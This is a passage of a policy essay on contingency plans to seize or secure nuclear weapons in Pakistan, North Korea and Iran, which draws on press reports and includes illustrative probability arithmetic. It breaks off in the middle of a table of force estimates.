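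In November Hersh made a different claim in the New Yorker. Current and former officials had told him that the Obama administration was negotiating secret understandings with Pakistan's military to let trained American units help guard the arsenal in a crisis. In return, Pakistan's army would get money for equipment, training and housing. General Tariq Majid, Pakistan's most senior officer, responded by ruling out giving any foreigner access to sensitive information about the weapons. *Hersh Rings the Bell on Pakistan's Nukes* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, noted that the United States had repeatedly said it had no intention of seizing the weapons.

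Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, did not believe Hersh. In *Sy Hersh and Pakistan's Nukes* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), he argued that Pakistan's army could get American money without opening its most sensitive sites, and trusted the Americans too little to let them in. He added that the few Pakistanis who knew the truth did not discuss particulars with journalists. He also pointed out that publishing any such agreement would have ended it, because the Pakistani public would never have accepted it. A plan that needs the holder's cooperation probably can't survive a story like Hersh's, though a plan for a raid can.

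### After the bin Laden raid

On 2 May 2011 American commandos flew to Abbottabad, killed Osama bin Laden and left before Pakistani forces could stop them. Pakistan's defences failed again later that month, when about 20 militants attacked a naval base in Karachi, held it for several hours and destroyed two patrol aircraft, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

That July, Windrem (2011) wrote in *U.S. Prepares for Worst-Case Scenario with Pakistan Nukes*, an NBC News article, that it was "no secret" that the United States had a plan to grab the weapons. He drew on current and former officials, military reports and testimony to Congress. The Abbottabad raid had encouraged people in Washington who thought that a series of lightning raids could secure the arsenal, according to a summary by NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Roger Cressey, a former White House counterterrorism official, was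 more cautious. He said it was "safe to assume" that planning for the worst case had taken place, according to Pakistan Today's *US has plan to 'snatch-and-grab' Pakistan's nuclear weapons*.

Musharraf, who was out of power and running for president, told NBC that a raid would mean "total confrontation by the whole nation against whoever comes in". He said that 18,000 soldiers guarded the weapons, which were dispersed in very secure places. His candidacy gave him reason to sound fierce, but Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani nuclear physicist who rarely agrees with him, also said that a raid could trigger war and that nobody should ever attempt it. Hoodbhoy said the weapons were reportedly in tunnels under mountains, in cities and on ordinary military bases.

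In November 2011 Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder published a joint report in the Atlantic and the National Journal. The National Journal's version, *The Pentagon's Secret Plans to Secure Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, argued that Pakistan had made its weapons much more vulnerable to militants by hiding them from Washington. In NPR's *Details Unearthed On America's 'Ally From Hell'* (2011), Goldberg said that American planners had "serious plans on the shelf". He thought, however, that neutralising the arsenal would take an invasion, because the weapons were in perhaps 12 to 15 places and many were on the move. An official of Pakistan's main intelligence service, the ISI, told the two reporters that the weapons were completely secure, and Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the article as fiction.

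In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the secret American intelligence budget. That September, the Washington Post reported that it listed the security of Pakistan's nuclear weapons among the most critical gaps in American knowledge. The leak revealed heavy surveillance of Pakistan rather than a plan to seize anything. A White House spokeswoman responded by stressing the two countries' long-term partnership, and Pakistan's foreign ministry said its nuclear policy was one of restraint and responsibility. Some Pakistanis had already taken comfort from American ignorance. Haider (2011), in *In all such articles, everyone plays to type*, was delighted that the United States remained "clueless" about critical parts of the programme after years of spying.

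### Nuclear weapons in ordinary traffic

The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) is the military organisation that manages and guards Pakistan's arsenal. After Abbottabad, its head received orders to do more to hide the weapons' locations, according to the Goldberg and Ambinder article as summarised by AFP (2011). The SPD then moved weapons and parts more often. It also preferred to send them in ordinary-looking vans in regular traffic instead of in armoured convoys. Goldberg told NPR that some journeys took weapons to plants for refurbishment, while others were meant to hide them from militants, from India and from the United States.

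Some of the evidence for this is thin. Goldberg and Ambinder had Pakistani and American sources for the vans, but their only source for the most alarming detail, that vans had begun to carry complete weapons as well as separate parts, was an unnamed American intelligence official (quoted in Hot Air's *The ally from hell*, 2011). Several other outlets, including Mother Jones (2011), repeated the claims within days, but they all relied on the same article and so do not independently confirm it. Pakistan's denial is also weak evidence, since it would have denied the story whether or not it was true.

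Press reports about American plans also probably didn't cause Pakistan to hide its weapons. Pakistan had already scattered them in 2001, when the public knew almost nothing about such plans. *Thinking about Pakistan's Nuclear Security in Peacetime, Crisis and War* (Clary 2010), published eight months before the bin Laden raid in Abbottabad, quotes a former American intelligence official who said that Pakistan moved its weapons secretly rather than in conspicuous convoys. Clary thought that Pakistan's planners were concerned primarily with India, which is reason enough to hide nuclear weapons. The Abbottabad raid probably did more than any news story to increase the movements, but Pakistan's generals had already learned from the press that another raid might target their nuclear weapons.

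Clary considered secrecy Pakistan's most important protection against outsiders, who cannot attack a site they do not know about. Physical security came second, and it conflicts with secrecy because strong fences and large numbers of guards show outsiders where to look. Still, he thought fears about weapons on the road were overblown. He expected a large security team to accompany any mobile missile launcher, and thought attackers would need a good deal of luck to intercept one. Thieves would also need luck to find an unescorted van, but if they found it, few guards would be there to stop them.

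The thieves would not need luck if somebody told them the route. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the van and the convoy are equally safe until an informant helps the thieves.

| | Guarded convoy | Plain van |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that thieves find it unaided | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance that they overcome the guards | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of theft without an informant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
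| Chance of theft if an informant gives the route | 1% | 20% |

Moving a weapon in a plain van helps hide it from satellites but does little to protect it from a disloyal insider. More journeys also give both kinds of thief more chances to steal it.

Clary considered insiders perhaps the most serious threat to the arsenal. About 70,000 people worked in Pakistan's nuclear complex, and some 2,000 of them had critical knowledge. The SPD and the intelligence services screened staff every two years, looking at their friends, families and political views. But air force and army personnel had helped try to kill Musharraf in December 2003 by planting a bomb on a bridge he regularly crossed. No reports suggested that those men had gone through the stricter nuclear screening, but Clary still called the involvement of military personnel deeply worrisome.

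If the claim about complete weapons is true, Pakistan gave up another safeguard. In peacetime it kept warheads apart from missiles and probably stored at least some warheads in parts, so a thief would have to rob two buildings to get a working bomb, as the Harvard expert Matthew Bunn put it. A thief who stopped a van carrying a complete weapon would only have to get past any code lock on it. A Pakistani nuclear scientist said in 2004 that every warhead had such a lock, but Clary could not establish how good the locks were.

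### American help and its limits

The United States did provide some of the help that Wolfsthal wanted to offer first. In 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell offered Musharraf assistance with nuclear security. The SPD accepted training but turned down technology it considered intrusive, according to a former SPD official cited by Clary. The New York Times put American training, equipment and other aid at around $100 million in total. In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, Lewis (2010) credits this help with making the arsenal largely safe in peacetime.

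The aid does not seem to have included permissive action links, devices that stop a warhead from exploding unless someone enters the right code. American law limited what the United States could hand over, and Pakistan worried that the devices might contain a hidden "kill" switch. Its suspicion was reasonable, because a state can install this kind of remote shut-off only with the holder's unwitting help. To fit the most advanced links, the Americans would also have had to learn how the warheads were designed.

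Less sensitive help creates a similar problem. An expert who advises on the fence around a vault learns where the vault is and how strong the fence is, which a raiding force would want to know. General Majid said that Pakistan would learn from foreigners only if they were not intrusive and Pakistan could choose what it accepted. Khan, in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*, complained that Western alarm about Pakistan's weapons was creating fear and mistrust between allies.

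Clary blames the leaks for part of this. He calls the steady stream of anonymous remarks about American plans "remarkably unhelpful", because they discourage cooperation and make Pakistani officials question American motives. Wolfsthal had meant the plan as a fallback in case Pakistan refused help, but knowing about it gave Pakistan another reason to refuse. We can't tell how much more help Pakistan would have accepted without the leaks. It had turned down some of the technology as early as 2001, and in 2010 American officials still called the cooperation a success.

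### The chance of getting every weapon

In *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (July 2011), Kerr and Nikitin estimated that Pakistan had about 90 to 110 warheads. If it had 100, and American forces would find and secure each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them would be p¹⁰⁰.

If the Americans had a 95 percent chance of finding and securing each weapon, which would be extraordinary for any army, their chance of getting all 100 would be about 0.6 percent, and on average five weapons would be missing. If the chance for each weapon were 99 percent, their chance of getting all 100 would be about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of getting them all, they would need a chance of about 99.9 percent for each weapon.

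But the outcomes for different weapons would not be independent. Several weapons would be in the same bunker, so a team that took the bunker would get them all. If there were 15 sites and the troops had a 95 percent chance of getting everything at each, the chance of complete success would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46 percent. Whether Pakistan's army cooperated would also affect every site at once. Suppose the chance of getting each weapon is 99.9 percent if the army helps and 90.1 percent if it resists, and that each case is equally likely. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of getting all 100 weapons rises to about 45 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which the army helps, because the chance if it resists is about 1 in 34,000.

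The first helicopter to land would also alert the guards at the other sites, who might move their weapons before the next team arrived. And if an informant lied about one hiding place, the same informant may have lied about others.

Even after collecting 100 weapons, troops could not be sure that they had them all, and they would have to keep searching a hostile country for others that might not exist. Kerr and Nikitin's estimate has a range of 20 warheads, and they warn that the true number could be higher. Pakistan might also leave some weapons out of any count it gave the Americans. Hersh raised this possibility, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) also discusses it.

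The danger from a missed weapon depends on who has it. If the state has collapsed and militants are looting the bunkers, securing 95 of 100 weapons removes most of the danger. If the government still functions and regards the operation as an attack, it can retaliate with the remaining five, and has reason to do so quickly before it loses those too. Krepon, whom Clary quotes, expected an attempt to end in "multiple mushroom clouds".

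### The case for planning anyway

Supporters of planning reply that an American president would need some option if Pakistan lost control of a weapon. Without a plan, officials would have to decide within hours which troops to send, who could make the weapon safe and where to take it. A search can go very badly even with months of preparation, as the looting of Iraq's nuclear and explosives sites in 2003 showed. Having a plan does not commit the president to using it. Wolfsthal admitted his proposal might seem extreme, but thought the consequences of being unprepared were too great to imagine.

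This argument is convincing if the plan is to recover one stolen weapon with the help of Pakistan's army, which is roughly what the former officials described to the Washington Post in 2007. It is much weaker if the plan is to seize the whole arsenal against resistance. A president who ordered that operation would probably fail to get every weapon and would start a war with a nuclear power. Press reports often did not distinguish between the two plans. Pakistan has had to prepare for the more hostile plan, whichever one the Americans intended.

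Supporters can also argue that a known plan pushes the holder to guard its weapons better, so that nobody has an excuse to intervene. Pakistan did improve its security, and Clary describes how the SPD took over the innermost ring of security at nuclear sites and introduced surprise inspections. He attributes such changes mostly to two scandals. A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in the nuclear programme, had sold its technology abroad, and two retired nuclear scientists had reportedly met bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001. Clary adds that the SPD has also tried to ease foreign worries, which gives the argument some support. Pakistan could ease those worries with more guards and inspections, but the risk that foreigners might seize the weapons gave it a reason to hide them, even from people who wanted to help.

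Clary sees no justification for discussing the planning in public, and he does not say whether private planning is justified. He also thinks the worst scenarios are unlikely. No coup by junior officers against the Pakistani army's leadership had ever succeeded, and Islamist parties had never won more than 11 percent of the vote. He would put most of the effort into keeping Pakistan stable. Yet he concedes that the Obama administration could not stop the leaks, because journalists will keep calling officials until one of them talks. Anyone who favours a secret plan for Pakistan therefore has to expect its existence to leak, and to count the damage to cooperation among its drawbacks.

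### A larger arsenal

By January 2025 Pakistan had about 170 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If the chance of finding and securing each one were 99 percent, the chance of securing them all would be 18 percent, about half the figure for 100 weapons. At 95 percent each, it would be about 1 in 6,000.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases. Afterwards India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, questioned whether nuclear weapons were safe in Pakistan's hands and called for the IAEA to supervise them. Pakistan rejected the idea. Singh was demanding international control, not threatening to seize the weapons. In 2026 the American debate about seizures has mostly concerned Iran.

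In December 2024 Jon Finer, the American deputy national security adviser, said Pakistan was working on missiles that could eventually reach the United States. Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, two former American officials, suggested in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that Pakistan might want such a missile to deter the United States from attacking its arsenal or from helping India in a war. Pakistan says its programme is aimed only at India. If Narang and Vaddi are right, Pakistan is no longer relying only on hiding its weapons from the Americans, and a raid that missed a single warhead could put an American city at risk.

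## North Korea: plans for collapse and war

American planners worried that Pakistan, a partner, might lose control of its nuclear weapons. North Korea is an enemy, and the United States and South Korea have planned for two situations there. In the first, the North Korean government falls and nobody controls the weapons. In the second, war breaks out, and the allies try to destroy the weapons and kill the leaders who could order their use. An American general acknowledged the collapse plan in 1999, and more about it came out when the allies argued over it. Hackers reportedly stole the war plans.

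### Why South Korea would not finish OPLAN 5029

In August 1999 General John Tilelli, the commander of American forces in Korea, acknowledged that the allies had a plan for a North Korean collapse, saying "it would be unusual if we didn't have one". The plan, number 5029, is for what officials call "sudden change" in the North, such as a coup, a revolution, a mass flight of refugees or the loss of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

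CONPLAN 5029, the American and South Korean plan for a collapse of North Korea, was only a concept plan, which outlines missions. The Americans wanted to turn it into an operation plan (OPLAN 5029), with specific forces, tasks and commanders, partly so that the allies could secure nuclear sites quickly. South Korea's National Security Council rejected the idea in early 2005. That April, after press reports about the disagreement, the council confirmed that it had stopped the work because parts of the draft might limit South Korea's sovereignty.

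The main problem was who would command South Korean troops. In a war, an American general would command them through the allies' joint headquarters, but in peacetime South Korea commands its own. The American proposal would have put the American general in charge if the North collapsed, even without a war. South Korea's constitution also defines the whole peninsula as South Korean territory, as Kwon (2026) notes in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*. To the government in Seoul, its soldiers would therefore have been restoring order in their own country under a foreign commander. President Roh Moo-hyun was also trying to improve relations with the North, and a detailed plan for its collapse was unlikely to help.

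In June 2005 the two defence ministers agreed to keep developing the concept plan. The subject came up again in 2008, amid rumours that the North's leader, Kim Jong Il, was ill. The new American commander, General Walter Sharp, said in a speech that the allies had prepared for instability in the North. North Korea's state news agency accused them of plotting openly and warned them not to misjudge its army.

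No finished version of OPLAN 5029 is publicly known. American and South Korean officials have said that American forces would probably lead in securing nuclear material. The public learned from the dispute that the allies disagreed about command, but not which sites they would go to first.

### The 2011 troop estimate

Bruce Bennett, an analyst at RAND, and Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, produced the best-known public estimate of the troops needed. In *The Collapse of North Korea* (2011), they calculated that stabilising the country could take 260,000 to 400,000 troops. Lind later broke down the total by mission in a brief for the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

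| Mission | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping order and delivering aid | 180,000 | 312,000 |
| Disarming the North Korean army | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Controlling the borders | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Combat and deterrence | 7,000 | 10,500 |
| Finding and eliminating WMD | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 263,000 | 405,500 |

Securing the weapons sites would take only about 1 to 2.5 percent of the troops. Keeping order would take far more because troops would have to protect roads, towns and food deliveries across the country. The lower estimate for keeping order is based on doing this in stages, and the higher one on doing it everywhere at once.

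Analysts usually base such figures on population size. According to the Asan Institute brief, easier past operations have needed about 4 peacekeepers per 1,000 people. North Korea had about 24 million people, so 312,000 troops would be 13 per 1,000. That ratio is cautious only if the population does not resist.

Bennett and Lind assumed a fairly benign collapse, with no war beforehand and no civil war afterwards. In a talk reported in Daily NK's *Lind Outlines Complexities of Collapse*, Lind described the North Koreans in this scenario as relatively docile and welcoming. She and Bennett knew that many analysts would find this too optimistic, and they warned that a violent collapse would need more troops. North Korea had about 1.2 million active-duty soldiers. If a tenth of them fought, they would outnumber the troops in the table's combat row by more than ten to one.

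The estimates also did not specify which countries would supply the troops. Even the low estimate exceeded the number of American troops then in Iraq and Afghanistan combined, so South Korea would presumably have to supply much of the force.

Bennett himself later said in *The U.S. vs. North Korea* (2013), an article about a Pentagon war game, that containing the nuclear arsenal would take 200,000 troops, at least 20 times the figure in the table. He may have assumed there would be resistance, or counted the soldiers holding the surrounding area as well as the people handling the weapons. Estimates for securing Syria's chemical weapons also differed widely.

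The arsenal has also grown. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that North Korea has roughly 60 to 100 weapons and produces enough material each year for another 7 to 18. Even if the figure of 3,000 to 10,000 was right for 2011, it is probably too low now.

### The stolen war plans

In September 2016 hackers broke into the South Korean military's data centre. The defence ministry admitted later that year that malware had infected about 2,000 computers connected to the internet and 700 on an internal network. It said the intruders had reached "some military files", according to International Business Times' *North Korean hackers accessed 'war plans' detailing US military response to conflict*. North Korean hackers in China were known to use this kind of malware. North Korea denied responsibility.

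In October 2017 Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker from South Korea's governing party, said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of data. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data*, the files included Operational Plan 5015, the allies' newest plan for all-out war, which reportedly contained detailed procedures for killing the North's leaders. They also included a plan for responding to smaller attacks. Gizmodo's *North Korea reportedly hacked US South Korean war plans* (2017) lists a third document, a contingency plan for South Korea's special forces in case of "sudden change" in the North. Of the three, this one probably most resembled OPLAN 5029, which the published lists do not mention.

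South Korea had confirmed the break-in, but the defence ministry would not comment on Rhee's claims, citing security, according to The Washington Times (2017). The ministry does not seem to have specifically denied that the hackers took the war plans. Korea JoongAng Daily says Rhee cited unnamed defence officials, while Courthouse News, relying on the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, says the ministry disclosed the theft in documents it gave him. If the second account is right, the ministry had already confirmed the theft to Rhee when it declined to comment publicly. The Pentagon said only that it remained confident in the security of its war plans.

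Investigators had identified only 53 of the 235 stolen gigabytes, or about 10,700 documents. They did not know what was in the rest, which made it hard to decide which parts of the plans to change. From a list of targets, for example, North Korea could learn which weapons sites the allies had found and move weapons to places not on the list. South Korean officials reportedly discussed revising their plans, but rewriting everything would take a lot of work, and keeping any part meant trusting that the hackers had not read it.

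The public did not learn about the war plans, or that anyone had taken them, until 13 months after the theft. If Rhee was right, North Korea had had the details for a year by then. Pakistan's generals, by contrast, could read about American plans in the newspapers, but the reports gave few details.

### A failed SEAL mission

The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Navy SEALs had secretly landed in North Korea in early 2019 to plant a device that would intercept the communications of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. The mission was meant to gather intelligence, not to seize or disable a weapon. It took place shortly before Kim and President Trump met in Hanoi to discuss the North's nuclear programme.

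A small North Korean boat appeared out of the dark, and its crew shone flashlights over the water. The SEALs thought the crew had seen them, opened fire and killed everyone on board. They then left without planting the device. Fox 26 Houston's *NY Times defends report about failed SEAL Team 6 mission* says the two or three dead were civilians fishing for shellfish. Military reviews found the shooting justified under the rules of engagement.

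The mission stayed secret for more than six years, and neither government has publicly acknowledged it. The Times relied on about two dozen unnamed people. NPR's *'New York Times' investigates Navy SEAL mission in North Korea* (2025) noted that NPR had not confirmed the account. Trump said he knew nothing about the mission, though the Times reported that it was risky enough to need his direct approval, according to Daily Sabah's *US Navy SEALs bungled secret 2019 mission in North Korea* (2025).

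The Justice Department has since made the story more credible by looking for its sources, which a government does not usually do when a story is invented. In February 2026 the department subpoenaed Matthew Cole, one of the two reporters, for his testimony and more than two years of his notes, according to The Straits Times' *US Justice Department subpoenas New York Times freelancer over North Korea story*. The New York Times disclosed the subpoena in August and called it an illegal attack on the press.

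The Trump administration may have broken the law by not telling the members of Congress who oversee intelligence about the mission. The Times reported that the Biden administration briefed some of them in 2021, after a new investigation. The secrecy that protected the talks with North Korea also protected the mission's planners from questions. Some military officials told the Times that there had been too little accountability for failed missions, and the newspaper gave this as a reason for publishing.

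The mission risked a lot to plant a single listening device. If North Korean soldiers had captured the team, Kim could have gone to the Hanoi summit holding American prisoners, or refused to go. The summit failed anyway, but no public evidence links its failure to the shooting. North Korea may never have worked out who killed its fishermen, or it may have known and kept quiet to save the talks, as Carson's theory of secret conflict would predict.

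The SEALs had rehearsed for months, but an encounter with one fishing boat ended their mission. A force sent to collect nuclear weapons would have to go much farther inland and stay much longer.

### If Chinese troops go in too

If North Korea collapsed, China would want to keep the North's nuclear weapons away from rebels, smugglers and probably also the Americans. It might send troops to the same sites as the United States and South Korea. The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday war games* quotes a scenario of "Chinese forces racing south while US and South Korean troops race north". The two sides could meet with little knowledge of each other's orders and start fighting over a site that both wanted to secure.

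Bennett and Lind argue that the United States, South Korea and China should plan together beforehand. They could agree on a line that neither side's troops would cross, or on which country would go to which site. China is closer to many of the sites, while the United States has teams trained to take apart nuclear equipment. A direct line between the commanders would also help if something went wrong.

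An example with invented numbers shows when talks could prevent a race. Suppose each side can either stay in its own zone or rush for all the sites. If both stay in their zones, the outcome is worth 10 to each of them. If only one side rushes, it gets 7 and the other gets 0, and if both rush, each gets 3. Let q be the chance that the other side stays in its zone. Staying is then worth 10q, and rushing is worth 7q + 3(1 − q), so staying is better if

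10q > 4q + 3, or q > 0.5.

Neither side wants a race, but each will join one if it thinks the other is more likely than not to rush. Talks could prevent this by making each side more confident that the other will wait. But if rushing while the other side waited were worth 12, perhaps because the first to arrive could decide who governed Korea, each side would do better to rush whatever the other did, and neither would keep an earlier promise to wait. Advance planning therefore helps most if both sides mainly fear loose weapons, and much less if they are competing for territory.

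China has officially refused to discuss plans for a North Korean collapse. It has a defence treaty with North Korea, and if Kim learned that it was discussing his fall with the Americans, he would have good reason to hide his weapons from China as well. Talks would also require China to reveal some of its intentions, and the Americans may be more careful about entering North Korea while they do not know how China would react. China may also not want to reduce the Americans' fear of a collapse. Han thinks China sees the North's arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence.

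The refusal may not have been complete. In a speech in December 2017, Rex Tillerson, then the American secretary of state, said the United States had talked with China about securing North Korea's nuclear weapons and had assured it that American troops who had to cross into the North would go back south afterwards. The assurance was sensible, but Tillerson gave China a reason to say less next time by making the talks public.

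Very little is known about China's plans. Park Chae-seo, a former South Korean spy, said at his trial that a Chinese intelligence official had told him of a plan to occupy the North down to a line between the ports of Nampo and Wonsan. Nobody has confirmed this claim. If it is true, the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon would be well inside the Chinese zone, and American troops trying to secure it would have to cross Chinese lines.

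### The 2022 law on automatic retaliation

Only Kim can order a nuclear strike, so an enemy might hope to stop one by killing him first. South Korea has been open about this idea. Its "Kill Chain" strategy calls for precision strikes on the North's missiles before the North can fire them, and another strategy threatens the North's leaders.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces. It provides that if an enemy attack endangers their command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets this as an order that Kim would prepare for people to carry out if he were killed or cut off. The law does not seem to describe a machine that fires missiles by itself. It also sets up a command body, appointed by Kim, to help him throughout the process.

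The same law allows North Korea to strike first if it expects an attack on "important strategic objects", which presumably could include a nuclear storage site. Helicopters carrying troops to seize the weapons might therefore set off a strike even if nobody was trying to kill Kim.

According to 38 North, Kim could have named a successor with authority to order a strike, but that person might have become a rival. He could have given authority to his generals, but he does not seem to trust them much. A prepared order let him keep all the authority while he was alive. But he may doubt whether anyone would receive or obey it during a war, which would give him a reason to use his weapons early. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, also thought that automating command would make a crisis less stable.

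The published plans may have led to the law. Kim mentioned Kill Chain when he explained why the situation was getting worse, according to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, and the law promises retaliation for exactly the kind of attack South Korea had publicized. Kim may also have known the details from the stolen files.

But the law was also part of a build-up that had started earlier. *DPRK’s Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, from the South Korean government research institute IFANS, describes the law as an attempt to fix in place a war-fighting posture that had developed quickly since a party congress in January 2021. By then, South Korea had been talking about attacks on the North's leadership for years. Kim could also know about the danger without reading the South's plans. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes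 that the allies had simulated such attacks in joint exercises.

The plans probably influenced the clause on automatic retaliation more than the rest of the law. Any dictator who alone controls nuclear weapons has to plan for his own death, but he does not have to announce the plan. Kim had a reason to announce his because South Korea had publicly threatened his life, and a secret order would not deter anyone. The threat seems to have been mostly a convenient justification for the wider build-up.

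### The constitution of 2026

North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's unification ministry disclosed the text in May. Article 89 now gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state's nuclear command body. North Korea later published a version of the text with the same provisions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*.

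Many news reports said that the constitution now ordered an automatic nuclear strike if a foreign attack killed Kim, but the sentence cited in one of them, ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), comes from the nuclear law and closely matches the 2022 text. Article 89 of the constitution, as given in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), mentions only command and delegation. Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University, told Kwon that a nuclear response might still go ahead automatically if Kim could not decide.

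The delegation clause is the main change, because North Korea had never mentioned delegating nuclear authority before, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute thinks Kim may want to make sure that killing him would not prevent retaliation, and that mobile missile units could still fire if they lost contact with the capital. It is unclear whether he would give up any authority in practice.

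Events abroad had given Kim new reasons to worry. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and an attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the end of February. In Lidovky.cz's *Pokud Kima zabijí, udeříme jadernými zbraněmi, hrozí KLDR*, Andrei Lankov, a specialist on North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, called Iran a wake-up call, though he thought automatic retaliation might already have been unofficial policy. The amendments came less than a month after Khamenei's death. If Kim was reacting to these events, secrecy about Korean plans would not have prevented his reaction, because the operations abroad were public.

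Delegating launch authority would make a collapse more dangerous for any foreign troops trying to secure the weapons. If Kim died in a coup, several officers might have both the weapons and the authority to fire them, and they could mistake the troops for the attack they had orders to answer. The allies would want those officers to know in advance that nobody would harm them if they kept the weapons locked up. To tell them this, the allies would have to make part of their plan public.

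## Iran's enriched uranium, 2025–2026

Outsiders learned of some of the earlier plans only long after officials had drawn them up. In 2026, by contrast, American officials talked about seizing Iran's enriched uranium during a war, while President Trump was still deciding whether to do it, and Iran could follow much of the discussion in the press. By the end of November 2026, there was no evidence that anyone had seized the uranium, and nobody outside Iran could prove where it was.

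### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared that Iran was breaking its agreement with the agency, because Iran had not explained nuclear material at several undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran the next day. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex near Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and the fighting ended on 24 June.

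Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while other American officials put it at about two years. Those estimates were mostly about plants and machines. The bombs had much less effect on the uranium Iran had already enriched.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the bombing began. At that level, nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done. The rest would take only weeks, according to Axios' *U.S. weighs sending special forces to seize Iran's nuclear stockpile* (2026), and the stockpile would then be enough for 11 bombs.

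Iran could move its enriched uranium, though not its enrichment plants. The uranium is stored as uranium hexafluoride in sealed cylinders about three feet (90 centimetres) high. The fluorine adds nearly half to the weight, so the compound weighs about 650 kilograms, which one truck could carry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Risky commando plan to seize Iran’s uranium came at Trump’s request* (2026) describes a satellite picture from early June 2025 of a flatbed truck carrying 18 blue barrels towards a tunnel entrance at Isfahan. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security thought the barrels most likely held cylinders of highly enriched uranium, but they could not be certain.

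More than half of the stockpile was in those tunnels, over 300 feet (about 90 metres) down, according to Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. The bombs blocked the entrances but probably left the cylinders intact. After that, neither Iran nor anyone who wanted to count or remove the uranium could easily reach it.

### How the inspectors lost track of it

Before the war, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. The visits stopped when the bombing began, and at the end of June 2025 the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, according to the agency's account in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency checks its nuclear material. In September he and Iran's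 foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution about the stockpile.

The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors measure a stock once, seal it and watch it with cameras, then mainly check for changes. If they cannot check for a year, they have to measure everything again. If 20 kilograms were then missing, they would have trouble telling whether Iran had hidden the uranium, the bombing had destroyed it or the records were wrong.

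Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit the next day, but then the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the same tunnel network as the uranium, though nobody has confirmed this. If they are right and the plant can be made to work, Iran could enrich the uranium further without moving it above ground, where satellites could see it.

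### "Go and get it"

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the first days they bombed Natanz and Isfahan, apparently to seal the tunnel entrances and keep the uranium inside. On 3 March a member of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether anyone would secure the uranium. Rubio answered that "people are going to have to go and get it", but did not say who.

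Five days later, Axios reported that the United States and Israel had discussed sending special forces. American officials were considering either flying the uranium out of Iran or bringing in experts to dilute it on site. Two sources said that such operations had been on a list of options that Trump saw before the war. Trump told reporters, "We wouldn't do it now. Maybe we will do it later."

Officials disagreed about where the uranium was. American officials sounded confident in public, but *US Considers Idea of Special Operation to Seize Iran’s Uranium* (Tirone, Mancini and Wingrove, 2026) reported less certainty in private. The IAEA had noticed sustained activity outside the Isfahan tunnels in the weeks before the war, and a diplomat in Vienna said this made it more likely that Iran had moved at least some of the material. A week later, Grossi said his impression was that Iran had not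 moved it, according to *Trump seems to have put himself in a position* (Madhani and Kim, 2026). By June, two sources were saying that American intelligence knew where all of it was, largely because of constant overhead surveillance, according to *US military rushed to prepare ground mission to capture Iran’s uranium* (Bertrand and Cohen).

Outsiders cannot test that last claim. A satellite can show a truck at a tunnel but not what is inside a barrel, and Grossi has said that Iran may have put decoys among the cylinders. Most of the uranium is probably where the Americans think, but securing most of it would not be enough, because 440.9 kilograms divided by 11 bombs is about 40 kilograms per bomb. A force that took 90 percent of the stockpile would leave enough for one bomb. If Isfahan holds 60 percent of the material (an invented figure, consistent with "more than half") and troops took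 all of that but nothing else, Iran would still have enough for four.

### Why a buried stockpile requires an occupation

The estimates of the force needed went up as reporters learned more about the job.

| When | Who described it | The force |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1980 | An old American plan for Iran, Project Honey Badger, in Tirone and colleagues | About 2,400 special operations troops, more than 100 aircraft and a heavy bulldozer |
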